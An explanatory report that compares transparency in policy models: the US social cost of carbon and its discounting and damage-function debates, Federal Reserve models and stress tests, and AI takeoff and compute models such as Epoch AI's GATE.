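# Transparency in AI risk models: lessons from climate economics and central banking

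## Policy models in climate, central banking and AI

A policy model is a set of equations that turns facts and assumptions into a number people can base a decision on. Climate economists have built such models since about 1990, partly to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the harm emissions do. Central banks use them to estimate how a change in interest rates would affect jobs and prices. More recently, researchers have begun to model how fast AI might improve, how much computing power it will have and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The officials who act on the results seldom build the models, so they depend on what the modellers disclose. Climate economists and central bankers have argued for decades about how much modellers should disclose, and AI modellers now face the same question.

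### From assumptions to a number

*Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest, 2026) gives the example of a state agency upgrading a building with one of three heating systems that do the same job. Option A costs $400 and emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide, option B costs $500 and emits 1 ton, and option C costs $800 and emits nothing. On cost alone, the agency should buy A. But the emissions do harm, and the social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190 in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which makes B the cheapest choice for society. The EPA report also gives a lower estimate of $120, at which B is still the cheapest, and a higher one of $340, at which C is.

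| Option | Cost | Tons emitted | Total at $0 a ton | Total at $120 | Total at $190 | Total at $340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 2 | **$400** | $640 | $780 | $1,080 |
| B | $500 | 1 | $500 | **$620** | **$690** | $840 |
| C | $800 | 0 | $800 | $800 | $800 | **$800** |

Total cost equals purchase cost plus tons times the social cost of carbon. The purchase costs and the tons are data. The $190 social cost of carbon is a parameter, meaning a number fed into a model's equations, whether somebody measured it, estimated it or chose it. The multiplication is a functional form, meaning the shape of an equation. This one is a straight line, so every ton does the same amount of harm. Solving for the prices at which the decision changes shows that A is cheapest below $100 a ton, B between $100 and $300, and C above $300. The agency therefore doesn't need to know whether the right figure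 is $150 or $250, but it does need to know whether $340 is a serious possibility, because C would then be cheapest.

EPA's $190 estimate is the output of a much larger model with four parts. The first projects population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300. The second converts the emissions into warming, and the third converts the warming into financial losses from harms such as deaths, poorer harvests and flooded coasts. EPA used three competing sets of damage equations and averaged their results. The fourth part discounts future losses, reducing them to a value in today's money. At a steady 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $138 today; at 1.5% it counts as about $226. EPA's $120 and $340 estimates differ only because the first uses a starting discount rate of 2.5% and the second uses 1.5%.

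EPA's estimates of climate damage depend on value judgements, the assumptions that answer ethical questions. EPA based its discount rates on observed market interest rates, but using those rates to decide how much the welfare of people in 2200 counts is an ethical choice. Whose losses to count is another value judgement. EPA's 2023 figures count damage worldwide, whereas between 2017 and 2020 the agency, under a presidential order, tried to count only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 estimates also omit most damage from extreme weather, which in effect counts that damage as zero. EPA acknowledged this and concluded that its figures were probably too low.

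### Six kinds of model

EPA's chain of modules is what economists call an integrated assessment model, which joins the economy to another system, such as the climate, to project outcomes and compare policies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) divides these models into simple and complex ones. Simple models, such as DICE, FUND and PAGE, fit in a spreadsheet, weigh the costs of warming against the costs of avoiding it, and are often used to calculate the social cost of carbon. Complex models take population, economic growth and technology prices as inputs and produce pathways for energy, land use and emissions. Policymakers use them to study, for instance, how the world could hold warming to 1.5C. As of 2018, almost none of the complex models included the economic damage from climate change, so a reader can't tell from the term "integrated assessment model" alone whether a result includes that damage.

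US federal agencies have applied the social cost of carbon in more than 150 proposed and final rules, by Prest's count, and at least 15 states have used it. New York and Illinois, for example, have used it to set payments to nuclear power stations. Canada has used it in regulatory analyses since 2010, according to the Government of Canada's *Social cost of greenhouse gas emissions*. It has fallen out of favour with the US federal government. Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that the occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none".

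A central bank macroeconomic model represents a national economy. The best documented is probably FRB/US, which the staff of the US Federal Reserve use. It takes historical data, estimated parameters and a rule for setting interest rates, and produces paths for output, unemployment, inflation and asset prices. *Macro Modeling at the FRB* (Herbst, 2018) lists forecasts, alternative scenarios and tests of different interest-rate policies among the model's uses. Its results also depend on assumptions, including how people form expectations. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) reports simulations of a one-point rise in the Fed's policy rate under two such assumptions. Output fell as much as 0.4 percentage points below its sustainable level when households and firms projected from past patterns, but at most 0.1 points below it when they fully understood how the modelled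 economy worked.

A stress test is a supervisor's estimate of a bank's losses in an imagined recession. It is used to set how much capital the bank must hold, since capital absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Federal Reserve designs the recession and uses data on each bank's loans and investments to project losses, revenues and capital. The 2026 test covered 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Unlike a forecast, the results are binding, because a bank with larger projected losses may have to hold more capital.

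The AI models are newer, and their types overlap. A takeoff model describes how fast AI capability grows once AI speeds up its own development. Its builder supplies estimates of computing power, research effort and the share of research that AI can do, and the model produces a path of capability over time. AI strategists use this path to judge how much warning governments might have. GATE, a closely related integrated assessment model from the research group Epoch AI, links investment, computing power and automation in a loop. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and the exact numbers as unreliable.

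A compute forecast uses data such as chip production, spending and electricity supply to project the computing power available for, or used in, training and running AI. It is relevant to people who plan export controls or power grids. Takeoff modellers also use compute forecasts as inputs, so an error in a forecast can carry over into their models. A catastrophic-risk model breaks a disaster into steps or causes and estimates its probability or expected harm. If a disaster needs three steps and the modeller gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the estimated probability of the disaster is 12.5%. People cite such figures when they argue over how much to spend on safety or whether to restrict a technology.

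### Five things called transparency

People who ask for a transparent model may want different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, Elliott (2020) observes that scientists tend to value transparency because it helps others reproduce and trust their work, while philosophers value it as a way to handle the ethical choices in research responsibly. A modeller could satisfy one group but not the other. For policy models, it helps to distinguish five meanings of transparency.

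The most modest form of transparency is a plain-language explanation of what the model does. A minister can learn from Carbon Brief's article that population and income drive much of the output of complex climate models, but she can't use the article to check any of their figures.

Published equations disclose more because they show the functional forms. Araujo (2023), in *Open-sourced central bank macroeconomic models*, regards a full account of formulas and assumptions as an obvious requirement but argues that code adds much more. A reader with only the equations must rebuild the model before trying a different assumption.

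Runnable code and data give an outside researcher a working copy of a model, while published equations alone leave her to rebuild it. Fed staff began using the FRB/US model in 1996 and documented its original equations that year. They also archived the code, coefficients and data after every policy meeting from July 1996 to November 2003, and *Real-Time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (2005) used this archive to study 30 successive versions. The Federal Reserve Board did not open a web page where anyone could download the equations, coefficients, data and sample programs until 2014, and users at the time still needed a commercial program, EViews, to run them. GATE's interactive website offers more than equations but less than the code, because visitors can change the parameters and see how the results change.

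Publishing a model's code does little to make its value judgements explicit. A file may contain the number 0.02 with no sign that it determines how much future people count. EPA did better by printing the results for three discount rates side by side, though few lay readers would realize from the column heading, "Near-term Ramsey Discount Rate", that the choice of rate involved an ethical question.

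The remaining sense of transparency is disclosure of how the result was used. Central bank staff sometimes change a model's output by hand before it becomes a forecast, which is known as judgemental adjustment, and Araujo accepts that a bank may regard these changes as too sensitive to publish. An outsider could then run the official code correctly and still get a different forecast from the one policymakers saw. Similarly, in the climate case, EPA's estimate of $190 is as well documented as ever, but the documentation does not show that federal agencies now have orders to leave it out of nearly all their decisions.

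### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Access to a model's code and data lets other researchers check whether its results are reproducible. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Some fields swap the two terms. The Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society, did so in a 2016 badge scheme, which matters here because many AI modellers come from computer science. The rest of this report uses the National Academies' definitions.

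An analyst who downloads EPA's files for the social cost of carbon, runs them and gets $190 has reproduced the estimate. This shows that EPA made no mistake between its inputs and its published table. If another team gathered its own evidence on heat deaths, crops and coastlines and also arrived near $190, that would be much closer to a replication, and it would help show whether the inputs are credible. EPA partly does this by using three damage modules from different research efforts, but all three use the same population and emissions projections and so share any errors in them.

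Even replicated results can be inaccurate. The committee illustrated this with arrows that land in a tight cluster at the edge of a target. The archer is consistent but wrong, which an observer can know only by seeing the bull's-eye. The National Academies caution that where the true value is unknown, close agreement may reflect only a shared bias. This could be true of three takeoff models that agree on a date.

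### Where the analogy breaks down

Central banks can compare their forecasts with actual outcomes. Brayton and colleagues ran a thousand FRB/US simulations starting from early 2014. Their illustrative baseline put unemployment at 5.4% at the end of 2016, with 70% of the runs between 3.8% and 7.0%. The official figure was published within weeks of that date. New data allow another such comparison every quarter, and economists at the New York Fed have used these comparisons to grade their own model's forecasts from 2010 onward, in a series that beSpacific reposted. A central bank can therefore keep much of its method private and still have its results tested publicly.

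Takeoff and catastrophe models have no such record, because they concern events without precedent. Parts of them can be tested. A forecast of next year's computing power can be checked next year, and a takeoff model that gets the early years badly wrong deserves some distrust. But a model can fit the years before a takeoff well and still fail once AI starts to drive its own progress, which is the period people consult it about. Climate economics is a closer parallel than central banking. Researchers can measure how a hot summer affects harvests, but nobody now alive will learn whether EPA's damage estimates for 2300 were right. When people can't check a model against outcomes, they have to rely more on inspecting its assumptions, so central bankers' practices may be too lax a standard for AI.

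The other difference is that most AI models come from small nonprofit groups, while EPA and the Federal Reserve are public bodies with legal duties and outside reviewers. In 2008, a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the US Department of Transportation because officials had put no value on carbon emissions. EPA put its 2023 estimates through external peer review and public comment, and answered each of the reviewers' recommendations in writing. The Federal Reserve invited comment on its 2026 stress test scenarios, then published its responses along with supporting models and data. Epoch AI credits ten people with building GATE and gives an email address for feedback, but no court or auditor will check whether anyone replies.

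Public status has not made the official numbers stable, however. President Trump disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon in 2017, President Biden revived it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in 2025. A nonprofit's model does not face that risk. A nonprofit also has fewer of the central banks' reasons for secrecy, since it holds no confidential bank records and sets no interest rates. But a small group may lack staff time, and Araujo counts preparing code for release and answering the questions that follow as a real burden even for central banks.

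## How discount rates and damage assumptions decide climate results

The official US social cost of carbon has changed with the government, but economists' own estimates also differ widely. In 2008 William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, published results that implied a figure of about $20 a ton or less. A review by the British economist Nicholas Stern had implied more than $200 the year before. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck used this gap to argue that integrated assessment models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He still accepted that emissions do harm and thought governments should start taxing them.

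His argument goes roughly like this. Modellers are free to choose their equations and many of the numbers in them, and these choices can change the social cost of carbon tenfold. Theory and data can't settle the choices, least of all for the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost income. So a dollar figure from such a model looks far more precise than the knowledge behind it, and Pindyck called that precision "illusory". (He also charged that the models ignore catastrophes.)

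Pindyck argued that modelers can choose their inputs freely, and quoted a colleague who had boasted, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces." He also asked what would happen if Nordhaus and Stern swapped their assumptions about discounting, the cost of cutting emissions, temperature and damage. Stern would have found a low social cost of carbon, and Nordhaus a much higher one.

Modellers have somewhat less freedom to choose inputs than this suggests. Pindyck wrote that what counts as a reasonable input is in the eye of the modeller, yet in a footnote he agreed with critics who placed Stern's assumptions generally outside the consensus range. Economists can evidently rule out some inputs, or at least call them unusual. But the remaining range is still wide, and the discount rate shows how much the results depend on the choice within it.

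### The discounting formula

Most of the models derive their discount rate from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

R = δ + ηg

- R is the yearly discount rate.
- δ (delta) is the rate of time preference. It sets how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further off it lies, for no reason except the delay. If δ is zero, the welfare of people a century from now counts as much as ours.
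- η (eta) sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if η is 3, an eighth.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, which Pindyck put at around 1.5% to 2% in the historical record, at least for the United States.

The formula therefore discounts a future loss both because it comes later and because the people who suffer it will probably be richer than we are and will miss the money less.

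Stern set δ at about zero and η at 1, while Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of 2%, Stern's discount rate, R, is about 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Suppose that climate change will do $1 trillion of damage exactly 100 years from now. The value of that damage today is $1 trillion divided by (1 + R)^100. The middle rows of the table combine one economist's δ with the other's η to show the effect of each parameter alone.

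| Choice of parameters | δ | η | R | $1 trillion in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0% | 1 | 2% | $138 billion |
| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $32 billion |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η | 0% | 2 | 4% | $20 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The two rates are only 3.5 percentage points apart, but the values they give for the same damage in the same year differ by a factor of 29. If a government could prevent the damage by spending $50 billion now, the spending would be justified on Stern's figures but not on Nordhaus's. The middle rows also show that η makes a somewhat larger difference here than δ, although only δ looks like an ethical choice.

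The growth rate, g, is a matter of fact, but it has to be forecast over the next century. If growth is 1.5% a year, the damage is worth $226 billion today on Stern's parameters and about $12 billion on Nordhaus's.

Stern defended his values on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus tried to match market data. Pindyck thought neither approach could settle the choice of δ, the rate of time preference. Financial and economic data suggest a δ of 2% to 5%, but they reflect the behavior of investors and consumers, and it's not obvious that the same rate should apply between people born a century apart. He also thought economists had little beyond their personal views to offer on why it would be wrong to discount the welfare of later generations. He concluded that δ is a "policy parameter" that policymakers have to choose, and that it could be positive, zero or even negative. The federal working group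 on the social cost of carbon used a central discount rate of 3%, without claiming that it was the correct rate. Pindyck described this choice as middle-of-the-road. At that rate, a trillion dollars 100 years from now is worth $52 billion today.

Pindyck seems right that no model can find the correct δ, but that alone doesn't make a model useless. Its result depends on the δ chosen, and anyone who knows the formula and the parameters can redo the sum above on a pocket calculator. The illusion arises when a minister is given a single figure without the δ it assumes.

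### The damage function

Damage is harder, because here the argument is about what will happen and nobody has the data. In the 2008 version of DICE, Nordhaus used this function:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius, and L is the share of economic output left after the damage from warming. With no warming, L is 1. If L is 0.98, output is 2% lower than it would have been without warming. The parameters π₁ and π₂ set how fast the losses grow. According to Pindyck, most modellers pick values that give almost no loss at 1°C, a loss of 1% or 2% at 2°C, and 2% to 4% at 3°C or 4°C. He called this "essentially guesswork". Nordhaus had pointed to a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, that losses could be 1% to 5% of output at 4°C. But the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment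 models, so the modellers were partly citing their own results.

Better data on small amounts of warming would not solve the problem. Even if economists established that 2°C of warming costs about 1% of output, many damage curves would pass through that point. The first column below uses the DICE function with π₁ at zero and π₂ at 0.0025. The second uses L(T) = exp(−βT²), an alternative that the economist Martin Weitzman suggested, with β chosen to match at 2°C. The third uses an invented variant that adds 0.00001 times T⁶ to the denominator of the DICE function.

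| Warming | Loss, DICE function | Loss, Weitzman's function | Loss, DICE function with added T⁶ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2°C | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3°C | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 5°C | 5.9% | 6.0% | 18% |
| 7°C | 11% | 11% | 57% |

At 2°C, the first and third curves differ by less than a tenth of one percent of output, which is far too little to detect in economic statistics. At 7°C, one implies a loss of a ninth of the economy and the other more than half. The added term is negligible at low temperatures because it grows with the sixth power of temperature, and 2⁶ is 64 while 7⁶ is 117,649. An economist could therefore collect decades of observations at 1°C and 2°C without learning whether the term belongs in the equation. Weitzman's function allows for larger losses at high temperatures than the DICE function, but once the two match at 2°C, they barely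 differ even at 7°C. A modeller who got similar answers from both published functions might therefore be reassured without good reason.

Pindyck acknowledged that economists had done good statistical work on how heat affects harvests and deaths. But that work relies on small temperature fluctuations over fairly short periods. It can't show what would happen to a country in the 20 or 50 years after a 5°C rise, because no economist has observed one.

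In DICE, warming lowers the level of output in a given year. Pindyck thought it more likely to lower the growth rate, partly because money spent on coping with heat is not available for research and investment. He cited a study by Dell, Jones and Olken, who used 50 years of data from 136 countries and found that higher temperatures reduced growth rates but not levels. Because effects on growth compound, a cut in annual growth from 2% to 1.9% would leave output about 9% lower after a century, and the gap would keep widening. Whether warming affects the level of output or its growth rate is a structural uncertainty, which no choice of π₁ and π₂ can resolve.

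The physical side of the models has a milder version of the same problem. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In a simple model that Pindyck borrowed from Roe and Baker, it equals the warming without feedbacks divided by 1 − f, where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. An f of 0.8 multiplies the warming without feedbacks by five, and an f of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, so a modest error in f becomes a large error in temperature. Pindyck allowed that modellers at least have scientific results to argue from when estimating climate sensitivity, whereas he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the damage function.

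The change in the working group's central estimate gives some support to his charge of false precision. The estimate was $21 a ton in 2010 and rose to $33 in 2013, when the group ran newer versions of the same three models.

### What the defenders said

In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied from the point of view of regulators. An agency that compares costs and benefits needs a number other than zero for the harm done by carbon. Metcalf and Stock set five criteria for a method of producing that number, including that courts and others should not see the result as arbitrary or politically motivated. They then compared integrated assessment models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and found that each alternative failed several of the criteria. They also proposed that the government treat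 the official figure as the current output of an updating process, which would make a jump from $21 to $33 less awkward to explain.

Pindyck named John Weyant, who has long organised energy model comparisons at Stanford, as someone who might argue that the models could help governments weigh climate policies if used properly. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguished between simple and complex models in much the same way as Carbon Brief. Pindyck's strongest points concern the simple models. A model that compares two routes to the same emissions target does not need a damage function, but it still needs a discount rate.

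A common suggestion was to give each uncertain parameter a range of values and run the model many times with random draws. Pindyck (2015) replied in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this "would buy us nothing". The table above illustrates his objection. Drawing a thousand values of π₂ produces a thousand versions of the DICE curve, none with the T⁶ term. Still, "nothing" is too strong, since the draws would at least show readers that the result is uncertain.

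Pindyck and his critics Metcalf and Stock were closer than the word "useless" suggests. Metcalf and Stock acknowledged considerable scientific uncertainty behind the estimates, and Pindyck agreed with them that the harm from carbon should not count as zero. They disagreed about whether a shaky number from a written procedure is better than a rough, openly subjective guess. Metcalf and Stock made a good case that the procedure suits a regulator who must defend a rule in court, but this does not show that the number is accurate.

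### The National Academies look inside the models

The US National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), requested by the federal working group, gave critics of the models more precise evidence than Pindyck had. The committee examined the damage components of DICE, FUND and PAGE, the three models behind the official figure. Given the same warming and economy, DICE and PAGE estimated annual damage in 2100 at four times FUND's level. This is partly because FUND includes farming gains at low levels of warming and assumes that people adapt to much of the sea level rise. PAGE, by contrast, includes an unspecified abrupt loss that may occur once warming passes 3°C.

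A reader could learn that much from the documentation, but the National Academies committee couldn't find where many of the numbers came from. Nordhaus had rescaled the damage in the 2010 version of DICE to fit newer surveys, but the details were not available. The committee marked the basis for that version's coastal damage as "undocumented". PAGE came with no detailed scientific justification for its damage parameters. Even after studying several versions of the code, the manuals and related papers, the committee could not understand the damage calibrations with much confidence.

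The committee recommended splitting the calculation into the four modules that EPA later used. Specialists could then inspect and replace one module without changing the others. Modellers would have to justify their functional forms and parameters and state which features rest on evidence and which on judgement. They would also have to let other researchers run and modify the code. The committee wanted an update roughly every five years, with peer review, public comment and an independent assessment. It warned that separate modules could miss feedbacks, such as climate damage that slows the economy and so reduces emissions.

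The National Academies recommended setting the discount rate with a version of the Ramsey formula in which the rate varies with economic growth, whereas the working group had used fixed rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. With the formula, a simulated future in which the economy stagnates gets a lower discount rate than one in which it booms, because people in the poorer future would miss each lost dollar more. The committee also advised against estimating total global damage directly, for instance by asking experts for one overall figure, because nobody could trace such a figure back to particular harms. This advice conflicts with Pindyck's preference for rough estimates that a range of economists and climate scientists would find plausible.

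*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the working group was disbanded shortly after the committee reported. EPA's 2023 report still followed the committee's advice, adopting both the modules and Ramsey discounting.

### US policy in 2026

Clark cited uncertainty as the reason when he told agencies in 2025 to stop putting a money value on emissions. His list of uncertainties includes discount rates, future growth and the economic effects of warming, which Pindyck had discussed, but also whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck had not questioned. Clark argued that dollar figures this uncertain would mislead the public if agencies compared them with firmer costs and benefits. Pindyck had much the same doubts but drew the opposite lesson, comparing emissions cuts to buying insurance and pointing to the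 case for a carbon tax at the government's own $21 or $33 as a starting point.

If an agency follows Clark's position and leaves carbon out of its sums, it gets the same total as if it had valued carbon at $0 a ton. In the example of the three heating systems, this makes the one with the highest emissions the cheapest, though an official can still weigh the emissions separately. Where a statute requires a dollar value, agencies must follow a 2003 federal circular. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* summarises the circular as requiring discount rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on domestic effects. At 7%, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $1.2 billion today.

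EPA has since repealed the rules themselves too. In February, its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) ended all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding they were based on. Trump said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026), the administration's own analyses also show costs, from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that by the end of September, EPA had also repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to find that it has no authority to set any. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has sued to stop the repeal.

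The power plant standards show why it matters whether an agency states the value it puts on carbon. Roy and Palmer (2025) estimated in *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* that a repeal would do climate and health damage worth four to eight times what companies saved. The R Street Institute, a think tank, criticised EPA for justifying the standards with a social cost of carbon of about $220 and a 2% discount rate. Both figures are open to debate, and R Street could challenge them because EPA had stated them. When EPA analysed its proposal to repeal the standards, it put no value on the carbon, according to E&E News' *Zeldin says he's saving industry. EPA documents tell a different story*, so critics have no figure to dispute.

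Omitting the dollar value of carbon can weaken the case of the side that omits it. In February 2026 the agency also repealed most of a 2024 rule on mercury and other pollutants from power plants. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save the industry $670 million, at a 3% discount rate, and slightly reduce carbon dioxide emissions, by 3.2 million metric tons over ten years. Under Clark's guidance, the agency should report that reduction only in tons, but at $190 a ton it would be worth about $600 million before discounting, nearly as much as the savings.

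### Value judgements in open code

EPA did publish its discount rates. Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020), in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling*, argue that modellers can publish all their code, data and equations and still leave their value judgements hidden. They worry that officials and business people have no time to read code, and that people who do read it may miss the ethical question behind an unexplained number such as 0.02.

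Economists and philosophers still disagree about the discount rate, δ, but after decades of argument most people in the field know that it matters, and modellers often publish results for several rates. Not all of them do. For the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, researchers put their scenarios in a public database but did not test how other discount rates would change them. The rate affects whether a scenario cuts emissions early or late, but users could not tell from the database what a different view of future generations would have implied.

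Bistline and colleagues find much less progress on distribution. A model that adds up dollars of damage treats a dollar lost by a poor farmer as equal to a dollar lost by a banker. Economists can correct for this with equity weights, which count losses to poorer people more heavily. With η at 1, a dollar lost by someone who lives on $2,000 a year counts 20 times as much as a dollar lost by someone who lives on $40,000. Many models use η in the discounting formula, where it shrinks the losses of future people because they will be richer. A modeller who applies η between generations but not between countries uses it only where it lowers the total. Two of the three models behind the official US figure could apply equity weights between countries, yet official reports gave equity no important role.

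None of the leading models could apply the weights within a nation, because none represented rich and poor citizens separately. In effect, they assumed that everyone in a country loses the same share of income. A country of two people, with incomes of $10,000 and $90,000, might suffer $5,000 of damage. If each loses 5%, the poorer one loses $500. If they split the damage equally, the poorer one loses $2,500, a quarter of her income, and with η at 1 the total loss of welfare is about three times as large. A model with one average income per country gives the same answer in both cases. No line of its code contains this value judgement, so a reader couldn't find it by searching the code.

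Technical language can also conceal a value judgement. Some models with several regions use Negishi weights, which offset the extra value a dollar has to poorer people, so that the model's optimal policy does not move money from rich regions to poor ones. When manuals mention these weights at all, they often describe them as equalising the "shadow price of capital". Bistline and colleagues want manuals to add in plain English that the weights can value lives lost in poorer nations less than lives lost in richer ones. Both descriptions are correct, but a minister who read only the first would not know to question the weights.

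They propose documenting models in plain language, reporting results under several reasonable ethical views, and having people from other disciplines review the models. They consider the objection that a wide spread of results could make officials distrust models altogether, and reply that officials may trust a model more once they can see which disagreements are about values. They did not test this with officials, so the objection remains open.

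The two cases suggest testing any policy model by whether a non-specialist can find its value judgements and see how they affect the result. A modeller could pass this test for discounting by explaining δ and η in a sentence and including a small table like the one for Stern and Nordhaus. A model whose equations contain only average incomes has no parameter to vary for distribution. Its modeller would have to state that it ignores who bears the losses, and then estimate, even roughly, how much the result would change if the poor bore most of them.

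## How growth curves and feedback loops decide AI takeoff results

AI takeoff models have a weak point similar to the damage function in climate economics. They describe a feedback loop in which AI progress causes more AI progress, and a small change in the strength of that loop can move a forecast by years or even decades.

The loop starts when investors pay for computing power (compute). Developers use the compute, together with better algorithms, to train AI systems that can do more of the tasks people now do. Automating those tasks raises economic output, and investors put part of the extra output into more compute. Some of the automated tasks are AI research, which creates a shorter loop in which AI helps improve AI without waiting for new chip factories.

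Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the shorter route into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which makes AI more capable again. His key question is whether this feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress even if the supply of compute stays fixed. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, it takes 0.9 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better.

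Tom Davidson built a model of the whole feedback loop in 2023. He split hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much more compute developers would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With the parameters he chose, AI that can do almost any cognitive work arrives in about 2040 in the model. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

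### GATE step by step

Epoch AI's GATE model borrows from Davidson's approach and adds an economy in which a planner decides how much to invest. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules, which turn investment into compute, compute into automation, and automation into output.

The first module counts compute in effective operations, meaning raw operations adjusted for the quality of the software. If a dollar of hardware performs H operations a year, and better algorithms make each of them worth S of the original ones, a dollar buys H × S effective operations a year. Research spending raises both H and S. For hardware, the equation is:

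growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

- I is yearly spending on hardware research.
- θ (theta) sets how productive the research is overall.
- φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending helps.

Suppose φ and λ are both 0.5. Once hardware is 100 times as efficient as at the start, the same spending produces only a tenth of the original growth rate, and restoring that rate would take 100 times the spending. Progress in GATE therefore speeds up only if research budgets grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. Software follows an equation of the same form, and a further term slows both kinds of progress to a halt as they approach physical limits.

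Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware only helps people who buy new chips. Buying chips quickly costs extra, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. GATE represents this extra cost with a formula whose exponent is greater than 2. If the exponent is 3 and the formula's other parameter is 1, the hardware needed to double the existing stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and the hardware needed to quadruple it costs 7 times as much as normal.

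In the second module, AI can do more tasks as the compute behind it grows:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × s / Δ

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is its starting value. Automation begins to rise at some level of compute, and s is the number of tenfold increases in compute since then. Δ (delta) is the number of tenfold increases between that level and full automation. Suppose f₀ is 10% and full automation takes 10³⁶ operations. If Δ is 6, automation starts rising at 10³⁰ operations, and each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. If Δ is 3, automation stays at 10% until 10³³ operations, and then each tenfold increase adds 30 points. The two cases look the same up to 10³⁰ operations, but in the second, governments would have half as long to react once automation visibly began to rise, measured in tenfold increases in compute rather than years.

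Developers can also make a system more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much compute at run time makes a system trained with 10³⁰ operations as capable as one trained with 10³¹.

The third module converts compute into "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs. GATE adds the human and digital workers on each task, then combines the tasks, assuming that they complement each other. Under this assumption, the tasks that AI can't do limit the output of the whole economy, just as a restaurant with a thousand cooks and one waiter can serve only a few customers.

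The table shows how strong this effect is, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of digital workers for the automated tasks. The elasticity measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The figures are multiples of the labour input before automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers can't change tasks | Displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks |
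|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If the other workers stay in their current tasks, automating half the tasks with unlimited labour only doubles total output. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of tasks. GATE lets users assume that workers move freely between tasks or that they can't move at all, with no option in between. According to the paper, this choice typically makes only a modest difference to the path of growth, despite the large gap between the columns.

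### The planner

GATE still needs someone to decide how much output to invest, and it gives the job to a benevolent social planner. The planner chooses consumption, investment and the use of compute to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth and t is time. The other two symbols are familiar from the Ramsey formula. β (beta) is the rate of time preference, which appeared there as δ, and η has the same meaning as before.

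In the climate calculations above, Stern and Nordhaus could disagree about δ and still agree on how much damage would happen in 2125. In GATE, time preference (β) affects the predicted events themselves, because a more patient planner gives up more consumption now to buy chips, and automation arrives earlier. A modeller can treat β as a fact about how patient investors are or as an ethical choice about future people, and the two approaches can give different values. A reader who sees only the resulting automation date has no reason to suspect that it depends on time preference.

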